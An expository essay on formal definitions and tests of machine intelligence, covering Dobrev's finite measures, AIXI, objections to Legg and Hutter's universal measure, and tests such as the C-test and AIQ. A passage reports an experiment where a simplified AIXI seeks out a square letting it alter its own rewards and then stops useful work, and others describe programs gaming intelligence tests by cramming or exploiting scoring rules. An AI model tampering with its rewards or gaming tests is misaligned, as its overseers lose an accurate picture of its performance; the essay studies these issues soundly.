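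A deterministic machine with 20 states and an alphabet of five symbols has 20 × 5 = 100 entries in its table. Each entry specifies one of 20 states, one of five symbols and one of two directions, so there are 200 possibilities per entry. There are therefore 200¹⁰⁰ such machines, or about 10²³⁰.

All the machines have equal weight, but simple worlds still count for more because more machines produce them. If a world needs only 19 states, the five table entries for the twentieth can be filled in any of 200⁵, or 320 billion, ways. Five entries take about 38 binary digits to write down, so each unnecessary state raises a world's weight about as much as shortening its program by 38 digits would in Legg and Hutter's formula. Dobrev's finite class therefore gives simpler worlds more weight in a similar way, although the limit of 20 states is arbitrary.

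Dobrev's own tic-tac-toe world does not belong to this class. A machine in the class may choose at random only between different observations, and each option must be equally likely. After the first cross of a game, an agent that looks at a neighbouring square should find Tom's nought there one time in eight. The agent can only observe that the nought is there or that it isn't, so a machine in the class could make the chance ½ but not ⅛. A version in which Tom follows a fixed rule might belong to the class, if 20 states are enough to run the game.

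The best possible program for the class, which Dobrev called TD5, calculates the average success of every strategy for a life of 100 games in every world of the class, and then plays the best one. The calculation is finite but far too large to carry out. Even with two actions and two possible observations, an agent can face 1,023 different histories in its first ten steps, which makes 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, strategies for those steps alone, and a life can last 100,000 steps.

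TD5 is the finite counterpart of AIXI, since it also maximises an average over worlds. It does not build a model of the world, and it has no plan after the hundredth game. Its strategy would still look like learning to an observer, because the best strategy for an unknown world uses the results of early games to choose later moves. Dobrev was looking for a program that understands its world, and did not think TD5 did.

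### One model or many

TD6, the agent that plans with the shortest deterministic machine that fits its experience, was closer than AIXI to what Dobrev wanted. AIXI also gives shorter programs more weight, but it keeps all the others that fit.

The two methods can recommend different actions. Suppose five models fit an agent's experience, one with a program of ten digits and four with programs of eleven digits. The shortest model predicts that the left button wins, and the other four predict that the right button wins. TD6 presses left. In a mixture, the shortest model has a weight of 1/1,024 and the other four together have 4/2,048, which is twice as much, so an agent that uses the mixture presses right.

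A mixture also limits the number of wrong predictions an agent can make. Suppose the world is deterministic and has a program of K digits, and the agent always predicts the observation with the most weight behind it. Each mistake rules out models with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, and the true model, which has weight 2^−K, is never ruled out, so the agent can make at most K mistakes.

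An agent that relies on the shortest model has a much weaker guarantee than one that uses the mixture. Each mistake may eliminate only the model it was using, and almost 2^K other models may come before the true one. If K is 20, the limit is 20 mistakes for the mixture and about a million for the single model. The second number is a worst case, since one observation usually eliminates many models. Both guarantees cover only predictions about the results of actions the agent takes, so an agent can predict perfectly and still miss a reward it never looks for.

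TD6 is especially likely to miss such rewards. Lattimore and Hutter studied a similar learner that adopts the simplest rule that fits its examples. In one illustration, it has to label the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is always the first digit. If it sees the labels of the first eight strings, which are all 0, the simplest rule that fits is that every label is 0, so it gets the other eight wrong. If a coin flip decides whether it sees each label, it will very probably find the right rule.

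Unlike that learner, TD6 determines what it sees by choosing its actions. If its model wrongly predicts that an untried action is useless, TD6 has no reason to try it and may never discover the error. In a mixture, some models may predict that the action is worthwhile, which can give the agent a reason to try it. AIXI can still stop experimenting too early, but it at least takes its uncertainty into account.

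Random worlds are another problem for TD6, because a deterministic model has to treat random events as if they followed a rule. In a game of tic-tac-toe that fills the board, Tom chooses from eight, then six, then four, then two squares, which makes 384 possible series of replies. Recording his replies takes about 8.6 binary digits per game. After 100 such games, a deterministic model would need about 860 digits for Tom's past moves alone, and they would not help predict his next one. A model in which Tom picks an empty square at random stays the same length however many games he plays.

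Dobrev later moved towards a mixture of models. The program in Dobrev's 2024 paper searches for the lowest level of complexity at which any machine fits its experience, then uses every machine at that level that fits. The machines have equal weight, so if three quarters of them predict an observation, its probability is ¾. A second version allows random events and gives more weight to models that make the agent's experience more probable. Dobrev expected this version to be far more efficient in worlds with chance, but still too slow to use.

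The scaled-down AIXI of Veness and colleagues can compute a mixture of models because its small models share so much structure. Programs that describe whole games, like those in Tycho, do not share structure in this way, so an agent would have to run each one separately.

### Who had the idea first

Several people arrived at similar definitions of intelligence within a few years. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published a formal definition based on a variant of Kolmogorov complexity in February 1998. Hutter introduced AIXI in April 2000, and Dobrev's magazine article about coping in an arbitrary world followed that November. In 2004 Professor Dimiter Skordev objected that Dobrev's definition was not formal at all. Dobrev, who thanks Skordev for the challenge, replied with the finite version in October 2005. Legg and Hutter published a short description of their measure in 2005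 and the full account in 2007. They had derived the measure from a way of ranking agents in Hutter's earlier work on AIXI.

In 2013 Dobrev described Legg and Hutter's work as an attempt to generalise Dobrev's own definitions, and complained that they had not cited "the Bulgarian primary source". Dobrev withdrew the complaint in the 2024 paper and apologised to both, having realised after reading Hutter's 2000 paper carefully that Hutter had published the main concepts first. In the 2024 paper, Dobrev also credits Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado with the initial definition and Hutter with substantially improving it.

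## Objections to the universal measure

Legg and Hutter's case for Υ rests on four premises: intelligence is success across many worlds, success in a world is the reward an agent collects there, simple worlds deserve more weight than complex ones, and the weights are objective enough that two people ranking the same agents will get the same order. Critics have attacked all four, and Hutter coauthored some of the most damaging results.

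### A language with one symbol for tic-tac-toe

Changing the reference machine lengthens descriptions by at most a fixed amount, but 100 extra binary digits divide a world's weight by about 10³⁰.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the choice of reference machine can decide almost the whole score. For example, any reference machine can be modified to run tic-tac-toe when the program is the single digit 1. When the program starts with 0, the modified machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as the original would. It can still run every world, and the programs for the other worlds are only one digit longer than before, but tic-tac-toe now has a weight of ½.

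The specialist and the learner with the same invented rewards as before now change places:

| Reference machine | Specialist's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe takes ten digits | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| Tic-tac-toe takes one digit | 0.534 | 0.213 |

Hibbard's own construction puts a longer row of zeros in front of the old programs. With ten zeros, all the other worlds have a combined weight of less than a thousandth, so no agent can score above 0.501. A specialist that earns the full reward at tic-tac-toe scores at least 0.5. To overtake it, a general learner would need more than 99.8 percent of the tic-tac-toe reward, so it could lose hardly any games while learning the rules. AIXI would do well on this machine, but only because it would start out more than 99 percent sure it was playing tic-tac-toe.

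Hibbard recommended basing the reference machine on an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations because numbers describe much of the physical world. That would prevent deliberate rigging. But ordinary languages still make some worlds shorter to write than others, and tests based on two different languages could rank agents with similar scores differently.

Alexander and Hutter (2021) suggested in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that the dependence on the choice of machine could be useful. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence, for example, could choose a machine on which chess worlds have the shortest programs. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up a single scale of general intelligence, because the choice of machine then determines what the formula measures.

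### How a bad machine traps AIXI

AIXI also needs a reference machine to set its starting weights. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed two reference machines that make AIXI perform badly.

Any computable policy, such as "always press left", has a prior that makes AIXI stick to it. This prior combines the usual mixture of all computable worlds with a trap that has 100 times as much weight. The trap behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent presses left. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 permanently.

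AIXI puts the odds at 100 to 1 that it is in the trap, where pressing any button but left ends all reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, it can therefore expect at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, from another button, even if that button would bring the full reward in every ordinary world. It expects the same reward from pressing left as in the ordinary mixture, so it presses left as long as that is more than 0.01. Experience cannot correct the mistake, because while AIXI keeps pressing left, the trap and the mixture predict the same observations and the odds stay at 100 to 1.

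Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because fear of "hell" keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy. In a task that rewards correct guesses of binary digits, the prior could keep AIXI on a policy that is right one time in three, when tossing a coin would be right half the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to collections of worlds that do not contain the mixture itself, by pairing each world with a copy that has the trap.

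The other machine works on agents with a fixed lifespan of m steps, like those in Dobrev's test. Suppose the agent has two buttons, left and right. Every program starts with m extra digits, and a 1 in position t swaps the buttons at step t. All these strings of digits have the same length and so the same weight, and half of them swap the buttons at any given step. Pressing left is then as good as pressing right, whatever the agent has seen, so all policies are equally good. These equal weights again make learning useless. The machine is strange, since it has no program shorter than m digits and loses its effect if the agent lives longer than m steps.

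Both results carry over to Υ. When scored on an ordinary machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Changing the machine used for scoring can also make an unmodified AIXI score badly. If the machine gives a weight of 99.9 percent to a world in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible intelligence score.

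The choice of reference machine matters much less for a program that only predicts. The program is shown the right answer whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. This limit does not hold for an agent, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats another argument that AIXI is the best agent. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. If a rival does better than a given policy in some world, it must at some point act differently. One can then build a world that, from that point on, gives full reward for the policy's choice and none for the rival's.

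Together with Hibbard's construction, this implies that if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, no ranking of them holds on every machine. For any two such agents, there is a world in which one earns more and a world in which the other does. A machine that gives either world a short enough description will rank the agent that earns more there higher. Legg and Hutter's ranking of a simple table learner above an agent that acts at random therefore depends on the choice of machine.

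### Looking for a natural machine

Nobody would choose these machines in practice, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but no one has defined a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010. He considered how likely one machine is to simulate another, given the length of the program it needs to do so, and looked for probabilities for the machines that would stay unchanged under this process. He could have used them to decide how much each machine should count, but no such probabilities exist.

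Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. But someone has to choose the standard, and the test is too easy to pass. If ε, the reward below which AIXI abandons its dogma, is 0.001, the machine with the dogmatic prior needs only ten digits to simulate an ordinary one. The ordinary machine can also simulate the dogmatic one with a short program if the dogma is as simple as "always press left".

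Dobrev defined artificial intelligence as a computable policy close to the best one, and assumed that this definition does not depend on the language used to describe the worlds. Under this assumption, the choice of language affects only the efficiency of the resulting program. Dobrev could not prove the assumption and compared it to the Church–Turing thesis, which is also unproven.

The comparison with the Church–Turing thesis is too generous. That thesis has survived because the many reasonable models of computation tried so far all compute the same things, whereas it is easy to build a counterexample to the claim that different description languages lead to the same definition of intelligence. Dobrev's definition gives equal weight to all descriptions of the same size and then lets the size grow. Suppose that in one language, 15 of every 16 descriptions of each size stand for a single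 world, where starting with action A brings victories forever and starting with anything else brings defeats forever. The best policy then starts with A, but it starts with B if we use a second language that swaps the two actions. Dobrev's own three languages, for worlds without chance, worlds with chance and worlds with other agents, may well lead to the same definition, but the general claim needs some limit on which languages count.

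### Too much weight on easy worlds

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the simplest worlds would still have most of the weight, and some of them require no intelligence. In one world the reward is always 1, and in another it is always 0, whatever the agent does. These two don't affect the ranking, since they add the same amount to every agent's score.

Worlds that reward a lucky habit are more of a problem. Suppose a world that rewards only the left button can be described in three binary digits, and one that rewards only the right button in five, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that always presses left scores 1/8, or 0.125, across the pair. A learner that gets 0.7 in each world does well in both but scores only 0.7/8 + 0.7/32, or about 0.109. Hibbard pointed out that on any machine a finite number of worlds determines all but a small part of the score. Lucky moves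 in those worlds can give a poor agent a lead that a better one cannot make up in harder worlds.

Hibbard also questioned the reason for favoring simple worlds. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, but the programs in Υ serve as questions, and longer ones are harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. Reviewers discouraged this argument, but Hibbard kept it in the conference version of *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*.

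I think the point is good, because the weights serve two separate purposes. AIXI has to favour simple worlds in order to learn anything, but a test does not have to weight worlds in the proportions that the agent expects. This freedom is limited, as Hibbard acknowledged, because infinitely many worlds have to share a finite total weight, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

Hibbard proposed a finite test that sets a minimum and a maximum length for the programs that define the worlds. The minimum keeps a few tiny worlds from dominating the score, and within the limits longer programs can count for more. Hibbard also wanted to give agents more time in complex worlds, because if rewards were discounted the same way everywhere, even the best agent would earn almost nothing in a sufficiently complex world. This objection does not apply to Legg and Hutter's original formula, in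 which the timing of rewards is part of each world's definition.

Hibbard later proposed a measure that needs no weights. The measure, described in *Measuring intelligence and growth rate*, ranks agents by how well they predict the moves of opponents that try to be unpredictable. The opponents are grouped into numbered sets of increasing difficulty, and an agent's score depends on how far up the series it can go. But somebody has to decide which opponents belong in which set, and the measure covers only one kind of game.

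### Worlds that punish

Alexander and Hutter found a remedy for lucky habits. They allowed worlds to punish agents as well as reward them, so that rewards range from −1 to 1. Every world then has a dual, which turns each reward into an equally large punishment and each punishment into a reward. Every agent has a dual too, which reacts to punishments as the original reacts to rewards. Whatever an agent earns in a world, its dual loses in the dual world:

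V(dual of π, dual of μ) = −V(π, μ).

On most machines, a world and its dual have different description lengths. Alexander and Hutter showed how to make them equal with a machine whose programs all start with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual, and after NEG it runs the dual of that world. Switching the keyword doesn't change the program's length, so a world and its dual have the same weight.

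On such a machine, the scores of an agent and its dual add up to zero. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0. This applies both to the agent that always presses left and to a specialist program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe without checking its rewards.

However, symmetry does not remove the bias towards a favoured game. Suppose that tic-tac-toe and its dual each have a quarter of the weight. A slightly better specialist could play one game to find out whether winning brings reward or punishment, then play to win or lose accordingly. If a single game has little effect on the total score, this specialist would score close to the maximum even though it could play nothing but tic-tac-toe.

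The cancelling can also hide real differences between agents. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* constructs a machine on which the contributions of all worlds except one, the Garden of Eden, cancel exactly. Two agents score 0 on this machine, although one is clearly better in the Garden of Eden. To separate them, the paper replaces ordinary numbers with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities.

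If environments can give punishments, an agent can have negative intelligence. Alexander and Hutter defend this as a measure of performance, but they also consider the case for ignoring the minus sign. A person who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test needs as much knowledge as one who gets every answer right. They regard Υ and its absolute value as equally valid measures of different things. On some symmetric machines, no program can always work out from an agent's code whether its score is positive or negative.

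Taking the absolute value partly addresses Dobrev's complaint that an intelligent program may do badly because it is pursuing another goal. An agent that wants the opposite of the reward now gets credit, but one that wants something unrelated still gets none.

### Intelligence without reward

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) rejects the idea that purposeful behaviour has to be reward maximization. Children learn how to apologize and take turns, and novices learn laboratory practice, by absorbing patterns in what other people do and say. In Ortega's theory, rewards are one kind of observation, alongside demonstrations, language and feedback.

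Ortega's ideal agent uses a mixture of computable programs, as AIXI does, but each program generates the agent's actions as well as the world's responses. The agent gives more weight to programs that predict the responses well, then acts as those programs would. Ortega considered a setting in which the world sometimes shows how a pattern continues and sometimes leaves the agent to continue it. For any computable pattern, the agent strays far from the right continuation only a finite number of times. The agent could watch someone who always opens tic-tac-toe in the centre and then do the same, without seeing a Victory lamp. It could also learn to maximize reward, if that was the pattern.

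Υ counts learning by imitation only in worlds that reward it. E contains worlds that reward each correct imitation, as a defender of Υ could point out, but in the ordinary tic-tac-toe world an agent that perfectly imitates a bad player will score badly, even though it has learned everything the demonstration could teach. The 2025 proposal to put values on whole histories would not solve this problem, because it still scores every agent against a goal fixed in advance.

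### Agents that are part of their worlds

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the world only exchange signals, so the world cannot damage the agent, read its memory or change while it is thinking. Real programs run on computers that are part of the world, so all of these things can happen to them.

Aslanides put a simplified AIXI in a maze where one square allowed it to alter its own observations and rewards. The agent searched for the hidden source of reward until that square came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then went straight there. After that, it received the maximum reward with every observation and stopped doing anything useful. A measure that equates success with the reward an agent receives would still count this agent as completely successful.

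In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter tried to state precisely the failures that critics commonly attribute to AIXI and prove that they occur. They focused on a version of AIXI that assigns probabilities to its own actions as well as its observations, as if a single unknown program produced both. This is closer to the situation of an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

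An agent that predicts its own actions can mistake them for evidence about the world, as an example based on Ortega's paper shows. Suppose an agent considers two programs equally likely. One presses left 90 percent of the time and describes a world where pressing left is rewarded. The other does the same for right. The agent presses left. If it treats this as evidence, the probability of the first program rises from 50 to 90 percent, although the agent has learned nothing about the world. Ortega's rule is that an agent should learn only from the world's responses, so the two programs stay equally likely until the agent sees whether it is rewarded.

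Υ also doesn't depend on how much time and memory an agent uses. Hibbard cited Pei Wang's argument that limited resources are an essential part of intelligence. He also cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far. Even Dobrev's finite TD5 would need far more operations than that.

Because Υ does not count the computing resources an agent uses, a program that does no thinking can get nearly the maximum score. Leike and Hutter noted that a program can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything it likes afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after step 90 make up less than 1 percent of the total, so a 90-step table is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. If each observation, including its reward, is a single binary digit, the table has about 10²⁷ entries. One can consistently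 defend this result by saying that intelligence depends on what an agent does and not on how it does it, but Υ is then a poor guide to programs that somebody has to run.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The remaining premise, that intelligence is success across many worlds, is of little use if nothing can succeed that broadly. In December 2025, two prominent figures in artificial intelligence argued publicly about whether even humans have general intelligence.

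Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them (Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*). His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

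Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he described brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

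LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two terms and argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, it has limited time, memory and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, evolution made people good at adapting to a limited range of tasks that mattered for survival.

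The chess example is weak evidence for this. It shows that people are not the best at everything, but they can still be able to learn a great many things, as critics of LeCun told Sullivan's readers. Dobrev's students, who failed to work out the tic-tac-toe world, are a better example of a blind spot, although the clumsy panel may have caused their failure.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is no stronger. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and with unlimited time even Dobrev's TD2 copes with a vast range of worlds. If that is enough for generality, then generality is too common to be interesting. People differ from TD2 in how quickly they learn, and that speed depends on which worlds they face.

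Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition directly, as "not feasible". They argue that no system with finite resources can be strong in every computable world, and that energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but those theorems assume equal weights, which Υ does not use. Υ also doesn't require an agent to be strong everywhere, since it gives weak agents a score too. The argument about energy assumes that learning one task does little for the next. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, though they stress that other tasks interfere with each other.

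Critics of the measure have a strong case that specialists are often more useful. They doubt that a system able to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will predict the structures as well as one built for the purpose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* similarly argued that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, because Google's self-driving system starts out knowing far more about roads. Google's system would, however, do worse than AIXI in worlds unrelated to driving.

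Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. This measure avoids a sum over all computable worlds, but a tester still has to decide which new skills to test and how much weight to give each. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the choice to tasks that have "utility", but leave others to define it.

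## Tests that sample many worlds

Legg and Hutter thought a definition of intelligence should ideally lead to a working test, but nobody can add up Υ over infinitely many worlds. A tester can still estimate such an average by drawing worlds at random and averaging the agent's scores in them.

### A thousand fixed worlds

Dobrev's 2018 test consists of 1,000 worlds, each run by a randomly generated Turing machine with 1,000 internal states. A program lives one life in each world, with up to 1,000 games per life. Its IQ is its average success, and the scoring and the threshold of 0.7 are the same as in the 2005 definition. A game that reaches 1,000 moves without a result counts as a draw, and another 1,000 moves bring a loss. If the program reaches a position with no possible moves, all its remaining games count as losses, so that a losing program can't protect its average by ending its life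 early.

Dobrev defines a program's global IQ as its average over all the worlds the generator could supply, weighted by how often each would come up. There are far too many worlds for anyone to calculate it. Local IQ is the program's average over the 1,000 worlds in the test. The generator always starts from the same seed, a number that determines all its random choices, so every candidate faces the same worlds.

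Most random machines make useless worlds. In many of them the player wins every game or loses every game, whatever it does. Dobrev estimated that as few as two or three machines in 1,000 are worth keeping, so a tester would have to generate several hundred thousand to fill the test. The tester filters the worlds by letting a random player live one life in each, and keeps a world only if that player wins at least once, loses at least once, never gets stuck, and has at most ten games that run too long.

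This filter also removes some worlds that would make good tests. Suppose winning takes such a long chain of correct moves that a random player wins only one game in 10,000. The chance that it wins at least once in 1,000 games is less than 10 percent, so the tester will probably discard the world. Tic-tac-toe against Tom would pass easily if the generator produced it.

### How many worlds are enough

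Local IQ gets closer to global IQ as the number of worlds grows. If a program's score has a standard deviation of σ from one world to the next, the average over N independently drawn worlds has a typical error, called the standard error, of

σ / √N.

With σ = 0.3, an invented but plausible value, this gives:

| Worlds in the test | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | ±0.19 |
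| 100 | 0.030 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | ±0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | ±0.006 |

Halving the error takes four times as many worlds. Ten worlds are too few to tell a program with a global IQ of 0.75 from one with 0.70, but a thousand are enough. The error in Dobrev's test may be larger than the error in the table, because the worlds are not drawn independently. To save time, the generator makes each new machine by changing ten ordinary states and a few special ones in the previous machine, so successive worlds may resemble each other.

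### The crammer

The calculation also assumes that nobody has fitted the program to the sample. The test worlds are deterministic, so a programmer can work out winning moves for all 1,000 in advance and store them in a crammer, which will then have a very high local IQ and a low global IQ.

In 2018, Dobrev proposed testing a program suspected of memorizing the first 1,000 worlds on the next 1,000 from the generator, and then on a third or fourth set if necessary. This is far more practical than Dobrev's earlier idea of searching for the shortest program that passes, but it works only if the programmer does not know the new worlds. Anyone who has the generator and its seeds can compute them, so the tester should pick a new seed after the programmer submits the program.

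Cramming can also happen unintentionally. Dobrev suggested using the test to breed intelligent programs by combining those with the highest local IQs and discarding the rest. Suppose a breeder starts with a million programs that all have a global IQ of 0.60, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.0095. The luckiest program will score about 0.65. Selection over many generations can increase this bias. A fresh set of worlds will expose it, but only once, because a breeder who selects programs by their new scores starts fitting them to the new worlds too.

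Dobrev specified the test in detail but left the coding to a future student, and had no candidate programs to try it on.

### Predicting without acting

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published an older test, the C-test, in 1998 along with their definition of intelligence. The subject sees a series of letters and has to give the next one. An easy example from *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two series. The first (a, z, y, x) runs backwards through the alphabet and the second (a, c, e) skips every other letter, so the answer is g.

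The designers measured difficulty with a variant of description length that Leonid Levin had proposed. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and uses the smallest total among the programs that produce the series. Unlike K, this quantity is computable, because a program that runs for too long cannot have the smallest total. The easy series above has a complexity of 9 and the harder one 12. The designers used only series whose simplest explanation had no alternative of similar complexity, which makes the expected answer much less arbitrary. But the calculations were slow. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program takes more than two trillion program runs.

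People who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on a conventional IQ test, but this doesn't make either one a good test for machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could get reasonable scores on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test probably covers only part of intelligence. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also rejected chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures, because each is a specific task, though a complex one.

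Dobrev's main objection was that the C-test's subject is only an "observer", whose answers have no effect on what happens next. Someone who trades stocks with imaginary money is in the same position, since their choices determine their profit but don't affect prices. An agent that cannot experiment misses much of what it could learn. In World 2, for example, an observer would find the edges of the board only if someone else happened to steer the eye into them.

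The objection is correct, and Legg and Veness made a similar one. It limits the scope of the C-test but does not make the test useless, since Dobrev considered understanding the world to be half of what an intelligent program must do. Dobrev wanted to score even that half differently, because a C-test subject either finds the whole pattern or fails, and nobody can understand a complicated world completely. Dobrev would have the subject predict every symbol in turn and spread its bets over several possibilities, so that partial understanding would receive partial credit.

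### A test that adjusts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test for any agent, including animals and machines much faster than people. They did not think a tester could just draw worlds using the weights in Υ, because the same few tiny worlds would keep coming up. They roughly estimated that the 16 or so simplest worlds would have about 95 percent of the weight.

They also require a useful world to be reward-sensitive and balanced. In a reward-sensitive world, the agent can always do something that affects its rewards. It may fall into a hole and stay there, as long as some actions in the hole are better than others. In a balanced world, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a random agent's average reward is 0.

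The tester can stop their "anytime test" at any moment and still get a score. It starts at difficulty ξ = 1 and gives the agent τ = 1 microsecond. In each round, the tester chooses an unused world of about difficulty ξ, lets the agent play for time τ, and records its average reward r. Then the tester updates both numbers:

ξ becomes ξ × (1 + r/2), and τ becomes 1.5 × τ.

At difficulty 10, an average reward of 0.4 raises the difficulty to 12, and an average of −0.4 lowers it to 8. The agent's final score is the average of r over all rounds.

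An agent has more difficulty cheating because the change in difficulty depends on the size of the reward. If any loss brought back an easier world, an agent could alternate between rewards of 1 and −0.01 and average about 0.5 without leaving the easy levels. Under the actual rule, an agent that has just earned 1 must accept a reward of −⅔ to return to its previous difficulty, so it averages only ⅙ over the two rounds.

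The time rule puts slow agents at a disadvantage. A 20-minute test fits 49 worlds and most of a fiftieth. The first 38 last less than four seconds each, so a person who takes four seconds to choose an action could not act in them and would score 0. Even with an average reward of 0.5 in the other twelve, this person would score about 0.12 overall, while an equally capable but very fast program could score nearly 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to matter, and it matters less in longer tests. They also described a version that counts steps instead of seconds. An agent that does badly in the timed version and well in the step-counting one is slow but intelligent.

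### Twenty people and a table of numbers

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified test of this kind, without the adaptive part. Each world is a small set of randomly connected cells. Two figures called Good and Evil move around by repeating a fixed series of actions. Good leaves rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves punishments. The subject moves from cell to cell and collects what is there, but has to work out which figure is which.

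The subjects were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. On screen they saw coloured squares, neutral symbols for the figures, and arrows that indicated rewards and punishments. Each person did seven exercises, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps, for a total of 350 steps.

A program played in the same worlds. It used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the program changes the value to

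Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest value in s′) − Q(s, a)].

The number α controls how fast the program learns, and γ how much it cares about later rewards.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

A random player would average 0, so both the people and the Q-learning program had learned something, and both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns. The difference between their averages was not statistically significant, and the published figures give a 95 percent range of about −0.05 to 0.09 for the program's advantage. The experiment therefore makes a large human advantage on these exercises very unlikely, though it does not prove that people and Q-learning are equally good at them.

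The program had some help, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose α and γ by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps. They used these four billion steps of practice only to set those two numbers.

The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, likewise planned to check whether the scores reflected the expected difference in intelligence. This reasoning is partly circular, because a test that is accepted only if people score highest can never show that they are not the most intelligent. A better argument for the same conclusion is that people can learn languages, trades and thousands of games, while a Q-learning program with a small table of values cannot. If the two get similar scores, the exercises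 must make little use of the abilities that only people have.

The design of the exercises supports this explanation. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, pointed out that the worlds were simple enough to handle with a table. The two figures and the player can occupy three cells in 18 ways and nine cells in 648. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so the player did not need to understand another mind. The exercises were also independent, so people could not use what they learned in one to do better in the next.

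### Worlds made of nine instructions

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), stays closer to Υ. Each world is a random program in an extended version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions. Two move a pointer along a tape, two raise or lower the number under it, two read input and write output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol.

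At each step the program can read the agent's latest actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. The tester discards programs that need more than 1,000 steps of computation to respond. A random binary digit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0.

AIQ is the average reward over the sample. It needs no explicit weights, because random drawing already favours short programs. The tester therefore doesn't have to find the shortest program for a world, the step that made the C-test slow.

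Legg and Veness compared six agents. In the longest lives, of 100,000 steps, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also gives credit to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, but sets its own learning rate |
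| MC-AIXI | The scaled-down AIXI of Veness and colleagues |

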